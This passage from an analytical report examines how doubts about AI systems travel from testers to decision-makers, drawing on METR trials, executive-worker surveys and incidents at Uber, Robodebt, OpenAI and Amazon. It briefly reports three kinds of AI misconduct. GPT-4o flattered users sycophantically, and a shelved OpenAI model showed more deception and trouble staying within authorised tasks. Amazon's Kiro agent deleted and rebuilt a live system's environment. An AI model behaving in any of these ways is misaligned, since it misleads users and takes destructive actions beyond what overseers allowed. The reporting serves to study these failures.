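The programmers had seen the AI fail often. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code, but they still thought it had saved them time. People further from the work were even more optimistic. When Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, the economists predicted a time saving of 39 per cent and the specialists 38 per cent. A chief executive's knowledge of a project is probably closer to the economists' than to the programmers'.

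The programmers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect match. They understood their own work well but misjudged how much the tool helped. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI slows programmers down everywhere, because the study was small and covered large, old projects with strict quality standards.

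In August 2025 METR, the evaluation organisation that ran the first experiment, began a second with newer tools (METR, 2026). It recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and collected more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. It paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first experiment. This time the returning programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 per cent less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, and the range for the returning group ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

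METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the study measured. Some programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR calls its results "very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement and is changing the study's design. Its options include running shorter, more intensive experiments and going back to giving everyone the same tasks.

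*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged in the follow-up. This seems to be a misreading. METR wrote the new figure as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, so the estimate for that group had reversed.

The reversal is good evidence for one part of the fourth view, that doubts can be out of date. An engineer who opposed AI coding tools in early 2026 because of the 2025 trial would have relied on a result that probably no longer held. Doubts about the bank's agent can become outdated in the same way when the bank changes the underlying model. But a newer model doesn't always fix a particular fault, and it can even be less reliable, as the tests by Li and colleagues showed. Wenzel's remark that today's AI is the worst we will have can also be a reason to wait. Delaying is worth more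 if a model due in three months would halve the risk than if no improvement were coming.

Other evidence suggests that practitioners lean towards optimism. In a survey published in May 2026, respondents typically said AI had made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest gain in the value of their work of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. *Vibe Coding* describes records from 22,000 developers, collected by the software company Faros AI. Individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. The records can't prove that AI was the cause, but they are consistent with a programmer feeling faster while colleagues deal with the extra mistakes.

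If practitioners generally overrate AI, a doubt from one of them deserves more weight, because it goes against the usual tendency. But the programmers in these studies were judging a tool they had chosen to use, while the bank's tester is judging an agent built for other people. Nobody has run a similar experiment on testers' warnings.

### When the expert is mistaken

Experts sometimes see a failure where there is none. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

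*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a more extreme example. It re-examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test. Graders had rejected the AI's answers to 98 of them. The review traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the test, four to the grading and only eight to the AI. Removing the faulty questions raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47 per cent to 79.

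As systems improve, errors in the test set account for a larger share of reported failures. Suppose 10 of the bank's 500 test conversations have the wrong expected outcome, perhaps because someone wrote them before a refund rule changed. If an agent handles all 10 correctly and makes real mistakes in five of the others, the tester will report 15 failures, two thirds of which are the bank's own errors. A programme director would be right to ask whether anyone has checked the expected answers.

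But the physicists found their mistakes by rechecking particular answers. Nobody could have done that with a general complaint that the AI was bad at physics.

### Making a doubt specific

The METR trial is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, but a poor reason to distrust a failure that a colleague can reproduce. To estimate how much time AI saved, a programmer has to imagine doing the same task without it, and nobody observed that. When a tester reports the wrong payment, someone else can rerun the conversation that produced it.

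The tester could put the same doubt to the programme director in several ways:

- "I don't trust the agent with disputes." The director can put this down to temperament, fear for a job or experience with last year's model.
- "The agent confuses similar payments." This gives the director something to look for, but not how often it happens or whether the current version still does it.
- "When a customer has two charges from the same shop on the same day, the current version disputed the wrong one in six of ten runs. The transcripts are attached." The director can rerun the conversations, check the expected answer and ask how many customers are in this position.

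The last version also makes the tester's motives matter much less. A clerk who wants the project to fail can still report a real fault, and a supporter can confirm it the same afternoon. If the bank has changed its model since, rerunning the conversations will show whether the fault is still there.

Testing can also cost less than either launching despite the doubt or delaying because of it. In the earlier example, with its 4.5 per cent chance of a serious fault, suppose a $50,000 test could show before the launch date whether the fault exists. The average cost would be about $73,000, including the cost of a delay in the few cases where the test finds a fault. Launching the staff tool untested would cost about $227,000 on average in failures, and holding the customer-facing agent would cost $500,000. Real tests are seldom conclusive, but at these prices an imperfect test can still be worth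 running.

But a demand for specific evidence can turn into a demand for proof, as it did the night before Challenger's launch. The bank's tester may strongly suspect a problem but have no spare week to investigate it. If leaders want doubts to be testable, they have to pay for the tests, and they should not treat an untested doubt as refuted.

Some doubts can't be tested before launch because they concern what real customers will ask, but the bank can still reduce the cost of being wrong. If it let the agent file only disputes under $200 and sent the rest to staff, a serious fault might cost $5 million instead of $50 million. The threshold would then rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, and the committee could launch the limited agent despite a 4.5 per cent risk.

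## Do executives and engineers rate the same systems differently?

The four views disagree about where a doubt stops on its way to decision-makers, but they all assume that the bank's tester and its launch committee think differently about the agent. Either the committee doesn't know what the tester knows, or it knows and gives it less weight. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly offer loose support for this assumption, since senior people report more confidence in AI than the people below them do. But none of these surveys asked both groups how often a particular system fails and then counted the failures, so they can't show which group is right.

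### The surveys closest to reliability

In April 2026, Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, published a survey about AI agents. It covered 260 people at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Some were builders (engineers and architects), and the rest were leaders, from directors to top executives. Of all respondents, 64 per cent said their organisation had put agents into use before its teams felt ready to support them (Sekuj, 2026, *New Monte Carlo Research*). Among software developers and engineers, the figure was 75 per cent.

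The gap between engineers and everyone else is wider than those 11 points, because the 64 per cent includes the engineers. Its size depends on how many of the 260 respondents were engineers, and the online summary of the method for Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026) gives neither that number nor the survey dates. If half were engineers, 53 per cent of the others thought their organisation had moved too fast. That share is at least half unless engineers made up more than about 56 per cent of the sample. This fits the third view, in which leaders know about the problem and go ahead, better than the idea that they never hear about it.

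Another question is more useful because it asks for a fact, namely whether the organisation has documented, agreed criteria for when an agent is ready for real use. Forty-six per cent of builders and 58 per cent of leaders said theirs did. If the two groups came from similar organisations, some leaders were relying on criteria that their builders had never seen or never agreed to. The sample is small, though, and if it was split evenly between builders and leaders, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 24 points.

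The builders' ratings were also partly guesses. Only 47 per cent said they could easily trace a failure through the whole system, and they were more likely to learn of failures from customer complaints or manual work than from automated detection. Of senior leaders, 82 per cent said they had clear authority to intervene, and 50 per cent had already found an agent using data or systems they hadn't known about.

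Dataiku (2025), a survey by the AI software company that also polls chief executives, asked more directly about reliability. The Harris Poll questioned 812 "data leaders" (directors, vice-presidents and top executives) online from 20 to 29 August 2025. They worked in eight countries, at companies with annual revenue of about $1 billion or more. Sixty-eight per cent said executives overestimate AI's accuracy, and 73 per cent said top executives underestimate how hard it is to make AI reliable before launch. Only 39 per cent said their top executives truly understand AI.

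These answers are one group's opinion of another. A programme director who says the committee expects too much may be right, but nobody asked the committee what it expects. Dataiku polled chief executives in separate surveys. The data leaders also have a reason to say that their bosses' expectations are too high, since 56 per cent said they were the people most likely to be blamed for losses from failed AI. They were not sceptics, however, since Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* reports that 62 per cent thought AI could already provide more accurate analysis than their own teams.

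Seventy-four per cent of the data leaders Dataiku surveyed said they would go back to a process run by people if AI got more than 6 per cent of cases wrong. The bank's agent failed 30 of 500 test conversations, or 6 per cent, so it would just pass. But this is the error rate data leaders say they would tolerate, so it isn't evidence of how often their systems fail.

Sinch's survey was the largest of the three. *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) reports that 2,527 people took part in January 2026, in ten countries and six industries, all at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. An independent panel company recruited them. Sinch asked respondents how confident they were that their organisation was ready to deploy AI agents that communicate with customers on their own and at scale. Sixty per cent of top executives were "very confident", compared with 49 per cent of vice-presidents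 and 43 per cent of directors and managers. About 840 top executives and 1,000 directors and managers answered, so the gap between those groups is too large to be due to chance.

Sinch describes the directors and managers as the people doing the work, but the sample had no frontline engineers. In the bank, this would mean comparing the launch committee with the programme director and leaving out the tester. The result is still relevant to the second view, because we would expect confidence to rise at each level if reports get rosier on the way up. We would also expect this if firms promote confident people, or if top executives feel obliged to sound confident.

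### Broader surveys of trust and progress

Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026) reports a survey by Asana, which sells work management software, of how well Australian organisations use AI. Between 31 July and 12 August 2026, 300 executives and 700 knowledge workers answered questions about their own organisations. The executives' answers scored 75.2 out of 100 and the workers' scored 58.2. The gap was 11.6 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones.

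Williamson's arithmetic predicts a wider gap in larger firms, since a report has to pass through more layers. But an executive in a large firm also has more AI projects in mind when answering, while a worker may know only one. The index covers how well AI fits into people's work and how well teams coordinate, so a tool that never made a mistake could still score badly. On a more relevant Asana question, 61 per cent of executives said that leadership had full visibility into how teams use AI day to day, and 36 per cent of workers agreed.

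Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers in August 2026, all of whom used AI at work and were at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8 per cent of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8 per cent of the 1,547 managers and 16.3 per cent of the 2,952 people who managed nobody.

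In Charter's data, the results for executives and managers are too close to tell apart, so the divide is between people who manage others and people who don't. Sinch's data show a steadier rise with rank. If Charter's pattern holds in the bank, the first manager to read the tester's list may already trust AI as much as the committee does.

Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, says in Batchelder (2026), *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, that AI is good at the summaries and high-level answers leaders want, "while workers deal with specifics where AI's gaps show". If so, both groups could be right about the AI they use, and the bank could learn little from either answer about an agent that files disputes.

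Charter also found that 81 per cent of executives and 71 per cent of workers said they always or usually check AI's facts before using its output. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Elliott thinks this is almost certainly because they worry less about losing their job over a mistake. The survey didn't test that explanation, but the behaviour resembles the third view, in which someone has a doubt and goes ahead anyway. Peck points out that Charter measured what executives say about trust, not whether they follow AI's advice on important decisions.

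The largest gap comes from a survey by WalkMe (2026), an SAP subsidiary whose software helps employees use other software. It found that 61 per cent of executives at large companies trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 9 per cent of workers. A third of the workers had not used AI, but this explains little of the difference, because even if none of them trusted it, excluding them would raise the workers' figure only to about 13 per cent.

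*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists with nothing to sell, found much smaller differences. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years, which gives little sign that executives routinely exaggerate. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. According to a summary of the study, employees expected a gain of 0.9 per cent. The groups disagreed more about jobs: executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected it to add 0.5 per cent.

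Yotzov and colleagues' often-cited survey found that executives use AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and that a quarter of them don't use it at all. But employees average nearly the same, about 1.8 hours. Programmers use it much more. Among those who told Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer website for programmers, how long they spend with AI, about 80 per cent said at least an hour a day. If hands-on experience makes people's expectations more realistic, the important difference may be between engineers and everyone else, including most of the employees in these surveys.

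### What developers say, without their bosses

Stack Overflow's annual survey covers people much more like the bank's tester. The results, published on 6 October 2026, include 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,304 people who answered a question about how far they trusted the output of AI tools and agents at work, 48 per cent said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Sixteen per cent trusted it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, another 16 per cent only for low-risk tasks, and 12 per cent did not trust it for most tasks. Only 6.6 per cent trusted it for many tasks including important decisions.

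The most common answer suggests that many developers trust AI more where they can check its work. A programmer can run a piece of code and see whether it works, but a wrongly filed dispute looks the same as a correctly filed one until a customer complains. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, and 20 per cent used it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

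The developers' 6.6 per cent and the 61 per cent of executives in WalkMe's survey are not directly comparable because they come from different questions. The developers had to choose among several answers, so someone who trusts AI with important decisions only after checking its work could have picked the first answer. The developers also chose to take part. Our World in Data notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey and that the results may not represent all developers.

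Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable, because the answer options on trust changed. Stack Overflow reports that 87 per cent of developers now have some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31 per cent in 2025, but the 87 per cent includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. According to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 60 per cent of developers had a favourable attitude to AI in 2025, and the share was only slightly higher in 2026, at 62 per cent. Most of the jump in trust probably comes from the new options.

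### More failures and more confidence

One of Sinch's results suggests that seeing failures doesn't necessarily make people doubt AI. Seventy-eight per cent of technical leaders, in areas such as engineering, security and data, said they had shut down or rolled back a live AI agent, compared with 69 per cent of business leaders, in areas such as finance and marketing. Technical leaders were also more likely to report incidents involving personal data (34 per cent, compared with 27 per cent). Yet 54 per cent of them were very confident in their organisation's readiness, compared with 43 per cent of business leaders.

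Sinch (2026) suggests that seeing how a system is built and run raises confidence, even when it also reveals more failures. This may be because someone who has quickly switched off a faulty agent knows that the switch works. Sinch reports that 74 per cent of the organisations had rolled back an agent after a governance failure, rising to 81 per cent among those with fully mature guardrails, the rules and software that limit what an agent can do. Better controls probably catch more faults, so a firm with no rollbacks may not have noticed its faults.

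But some people who deal with failures are less confident. Only 38 per cent of chief information security officers and 45 per cent of chief product officers were very confident, compared with 60 per cent of top executives overall. Sinch says this is because people closer to the consequences trust AI less, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation for the technical leaders. Both could be true if seniority, technical knowledge and responsibility for failures each affect confidence separately. The technical leaders may also have been more senior on average. Readers can't tell, because Sinch's account doesn't break down the results by rank and type of job together.

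Other results suggest that senior people also recognise AI risks and act on them. In Dataiku's survey, 52 per cent of the data leaders said they had delayed or blocked an agent because they couldn't explain its decisions. In Asana's survey, 72 per cent of executives said staff use AI tools without the organisation's approval, compared with about half of workers (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*). The executives were more aware of this risk, or at least readier to admit it.

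### How a gap can appear without a disagreement

Suppose the bank runs ten agents. Eight work well and need five engineers each, while two are in trouble and have 30 engineers each. An executive would correctly say that 80 per cent of the agents are ready. But 60 of the 100 engineers work on an agent in trouble, so only 40 per cent would say, also correctly, that their own agent is ready. A survey would show a 40-point gap even though everyone at the bank agrees about every agent. Troubled projects often do attract more staff, so surveys about "your organisation's AI" could easily overstate disagreement this way.

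The surveys may also compare people from different firms. Lagonsin notes that Asana sampled executives and workers independently and did not pair managers with their own staff. Sinch refers to different leaders "at the same organizations", but its description of the method mentions only individuals from a panel. WalkMe may be an exception, because it describes its workers and executives as being at the same companies. But its figures of 61 and 9 per cent pool all the executives and all the workers, so they can't show how many firms have a gap or how large it is at any one firm.

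Unmatched samples are less of a problem when estimating an average gap. If a survey drew executives and workers at random from the same set of firms, the difference between the groups would fairly estimate the typical gap. Online panels are not random, though, and the two groups may come from different kinds of firm. Expectations vary with firm size as well as rank. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* that larger companies expect AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller firms expect modest gains. In Asana's case the gap appears among both smaller and larger organisations, so a difference in firm size can't explain all of it.

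The questions differ as much as the samples do. The table compares the most senior group in each survey with the most junior.

| Survey | What people rated | Senior group | Junior group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Their organisation has documented, agreed launch criteria | 58% | 46% | 12 |
| Sinch | Very confident of being ready for customer-facing agents | 60% | 43% | 17 |
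| Asana | How well their organisation puts AI to use, out of 100 | 75 | 58 | 17 |
| Charter | They trust AI more than their own judgement | 33% | 16% | 17 |
| WalkMe | They trust AI for complex, business-critical decisions | 61% | 9% | 52 |

Three of the gaps are about 17 points, but this is a coincidence because one concerns readiness, another management, and the third trust in a tool compared with oneself. None of the questions covers how often a system does its task correctly or how bad its failures are. An executive could be very confident that the bank is ready for the agent because it has hired enough staff to correct mistakes, and the tester could agree but still expect many mistakes.

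Most of the sponsors also sell a remedy for the gap they found. Monte Carlo found that builders can't see what their agents are doing, and it sells monitoring. It also says it is not arguing for a slowdown, and its customers would probably not welcome one. WalkMe makes money when employees use more software. Its main complaint in *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) is that most employees use AI for small tasks, which it calls "the most expensive spell checker ever built".

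The figures may still be accurate. The more likely problem is that companies ask and publish selectively, because a survey showing that executives and engineers agree would get less publicity. Published gaps are therefore probably larger than those a wider range of questions would find in the same groups. But the direction is hard to dismiss, since Charter, whose business is research, found that executives trust AI more than workers do.

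### Comparing the estimates with a failure rate

No published study seems to have collected estimates from a firm's executives and engineers about the same AI system and compared both with its measured failure rate. Li and colleagues measured how often agents fail but didn't ask anyone to predict the rate. METR compared programmers' forecasts with measurements, but the forecasts were about time saved, not reliability. Outsiders also made forecasts, but they were not the programmers' bosses. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews about how teams build and evaluate agents, but it covers only the builders' side.

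The closest example is still NASA's space shuttle. Feynman collected estimates of its failure risk from engineers and managers, and both can be roughly checked against the shuttle's full flight record, which was complete only in 2011. The managers were much further off, but the engineers were also too optimistic. A survey of confidence would have shown only that one group was less confident than the other, not that both were too optimistic.

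The bank could run the comparison itself. Before the launch meeting, the tester, the tester's manager, the programme director and each committee member would write down, without conferring, how many of the next 1,000 disputes they expect the agent to get wrong. After a limited launch, staff would check a random 300 disputes against what the customers had asked for. If the committee had predicted 1 per cent and the tester 5 per cent, the committee would expect about 3 errors in the sample and the tester about 15. If the bank sided with the tester at eight or more errors and with the committee otherwise, it would choose wrongly less than 2 per cent of the time, whichever of the two was right. A count of 40 would mean both were wrong. If both predictions were ten times lower, staff would have to check 3,000 disputes to be equally sure.

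The committee could make a second estimate after reading the tester's full list of failures. If the estimate rose sharply, the reports the committee normally receives must have left something out. If it stayed low, the members were discounting what the tester had seen, and the 300 checked disputes would show whether they were right to do so. If their first estimate already matched the tester's and they launched anyway, the two sides agreed about reliability, and the bank would have to ask what the committee thought a wrongly decided dispute would cost.

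## Was the fault known, and where did the warning stop?

Incident records can sometimes trace what happened to one person's doubt, because investigators and reporters collect the emails. Surveys can't, though they can show that executives and engineers hold different opinions. In four cases, people inside the organisation raised doubts beforehand or said later that the trouble was foreseeable. Each doubt had to go through the same five steps, from someone noticing the fault to the decision-maker acting on it.

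Unlike the bank, Uber and OpenAI were developing their own systems, and the Australian scheme used no machine learning. Amazon's case is closest to the bank's, because its engineers used AI agents in the company's own operations.

### Uber's test cars

In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the system failed.

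The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never determined that she was crossing. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to prevent violent stops after false alarms and give the operator time to take over. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

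People at Uber knew about several of the weaknesses behind this. The software could not predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might cross the road. Yet the people who trained Uber's operators expected jaywalkers and had operators practise with motorised dummies that acted as jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones, and the test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Possibly nobody connected the trainers' expectation with the software's limitation, in which case nobody had formed a doubt to report.

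Another weakness was having only one operator in each car. Until autumn 2017 one person watched the road while a second recorded what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that leaders were telling operators to "crush miles", and that by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told the magazine that his fellow trainers were "very uneasy" about the switch to one operator. Some employees heard that the change was meant to save on labour costs, which Uber denies. If the trainers told only one another, nobody who could restore the second operator heard their concerns.

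On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and its vice-president of software. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that backup drivers lacked proper training. The Information published the email nine months later in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018).

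MyJoyOnline quotes Miller on a car that drove along the pavement for several metres, and describes another vehicle having to swerve to avoid a collision. He complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or even weeks. He asked Uber to cut the fleet by up to 85 per cent, stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately. He also wanted two operators in each car again.

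A summary can depend heavily on what it counts. Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, which would be about a dozen times that month. According to the NTSB, Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents over the previous year and a half that happened while the cars were driving themselves. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Both accounts could be true if most of the damage Miller described happened while people were driving, or was too slight to record as a crash. But an executive who saw only Uber's 37 cases would have concluded that other motorists were the problem.

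A colleague quoted in Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* (2018) said that nobody replied to Miller and that he resigned three days after sending the email. Testing continued. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Uber discussed Miller's concerns in an internal safety review after the crash.

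The evidence that leaders heard the warning and went ahead anyway is weaker here than for the Challenger teleconference, where managers argued about the danger for hours. Only three working days separated the email from the weekend of the crash, and nobody has shown that the recipients read it carefully or that they weighed it and decided to continue. An executive could also have attributed the email to Miller's loyalty to Anthony Levandowski, his former boss, whom Uber had fired. That would have been a poor reason to ignore it, since anyone could have checked the incidents in the logs.

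The unread logs are stronger evidence than the unanswered email because they show a habit rather than a single week. Incident reports can't persuade anyone unless someone has the job of reading them, and Uber's self-driving unit, with over 1,000 staff, had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled safety, without experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

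Miller was right about the conditions that made a crash likely, but the published passages of his email don't mention phones or jaywalkers. His remedies would probably still have helped. A second person in the car could have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away. If crashes rise in proportion to the number of cars on the road, the largest fleet cut he suggested would have reduced the risk by about 85 per cent.

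When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and drove only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, which it had previously disabled during self-driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber set up a safety department independent of the development team, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

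The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the collision, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Someone who read only the probable cause would blame the most junior person involved. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine.

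### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only total earnings over a longer period. The system spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had declared, and treated any difference as a possible debt.

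Suppose a student earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly, as 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system treats that 1,000 dollars as undeclared income in every fortnight for which she claimed, and she owes money unless she can prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years ago. Officials had used averaging before, but staff had usually made further checks. The scheme removed most of those checks and sent out far more demands.

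In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. Early in 2015, a briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, said that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that it would not. The warning therefore disappeared between the minister's briefing and the Cabinet papers.

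In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who handled the debts, raised a second warning in early 2017, when she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services. She objected that officers no longer made the checks that had once caught wrong debts. Like Miller, she bypassed the managers who could have softened her warning, but the department kept averaging people's income for nearly three more years.

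By then it had plenty of other warnings. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court settled the question. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, and the department never had the draft finalised. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion, and the government stopped the practice that November. The following year it announced refunds of about 720 million Australian dollars on 470,000 debts.

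Robodebt supports two of the explanations. The legal advice weakened on the way to Cabinet, and the staff's objections reached senior officials who went ahead. It gives little support to the view that leaders are often right to discount doubts. Leaders could have settled the doubt about Robodebt before launch by getting a legal opinion, which costs far less than testing whether an AI agent confuses similar payments. But they had promised large savings from the scheme, which gave them a reason not to ask. Benefit claimants bore the losses, which did not appear in the department's budget until the refunds.

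Taylor's position was more like the bank tester's than the lawyers' was. She saw individual cases go wrong and could describe the missing check. But her objection could not be decisive without a legal judgement, which people in another department had to make.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used for most conversations in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May the company published an unusually frank account of the launch, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

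Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to a model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the fault, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

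OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to launch on favourable numbers despite the testers' vague doubt. It launched, and later called that the wrong decision. The doubt had reached the decision-makers, who considered it, by OpenAI's account. It did not stop the launch, partly because the testers could not say what was wrong, which made it hard for anyone to judge how serious the problem was.

This is the clearest case of leaders discounting a doubt for a reason they could defend at the time. A reasonable committee might trust several sets of results over a few testers' impressions. But the results were less independent than they looked. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a trial that measured how much users liked the model would count some of the fault as success. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and thought this had weakened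 the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The bank could make the same mistake by measuring customer satisfaction immediately after each conversation. If the agent has just disputed the wrong payment, the customer doesn't know it yet and may give five stars, which would seem to contradict the tester.

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including poor reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics were good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address the point where the testers' doubts had failed to stop the launch. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, and no outside investigator has established whether the testers' warnings were as mild as "slightly off".

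### A release that did not happen

In September 2026, a doubt inside OpenAI did stop a release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

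In 2025 the doubt was a feeling that something was off, which conflicted with the metrics. The 2026 doubt was a test result below a standard OpenAI had already set, so nobody had to argue that an impression should outweigh the metrics. The wait may also have harmed OpenAI relatively little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's experience in 2025 may have made it more cautious, but a single comparison can't separate that from the difference in evidence, or from the greater danger of a more capable model that deceives people.

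### Amazon's outages

Two newspaper reports, one in February 2026 and the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* in March, linked AI coding tools to outages at Amazon. Amazon published a rebuttal each time. The company and the newspapers disagree about the causes, which no outside investigator has examined.

The February report concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a live system in mid-December 2025. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Employees also described a second incident with another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent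 work without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and in both incidents nobody else had to approve the changes.

Amazon replied that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the December interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption had affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. The company had since added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems. It said it did so because it tries to learn from every incident, not because this one had a large impact.

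Amazon also told reporters that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the company had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It called the involvement of AI a coincidence.

The rebuttal also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened at Amazon but outside AWS. So the two sides seem to agree that there was a second incident but disagree about which Amazon business it happened in.

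Amazon and the employees agree about more of the December outage than the headlines suggest. Both accept that an engineer had too much access and that an AI agent used it. Amazon regards the access as the cause, while the employees objected to letting an agent use it unsupervised. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might have hesitated. Amazon's new review rule would help in either case.

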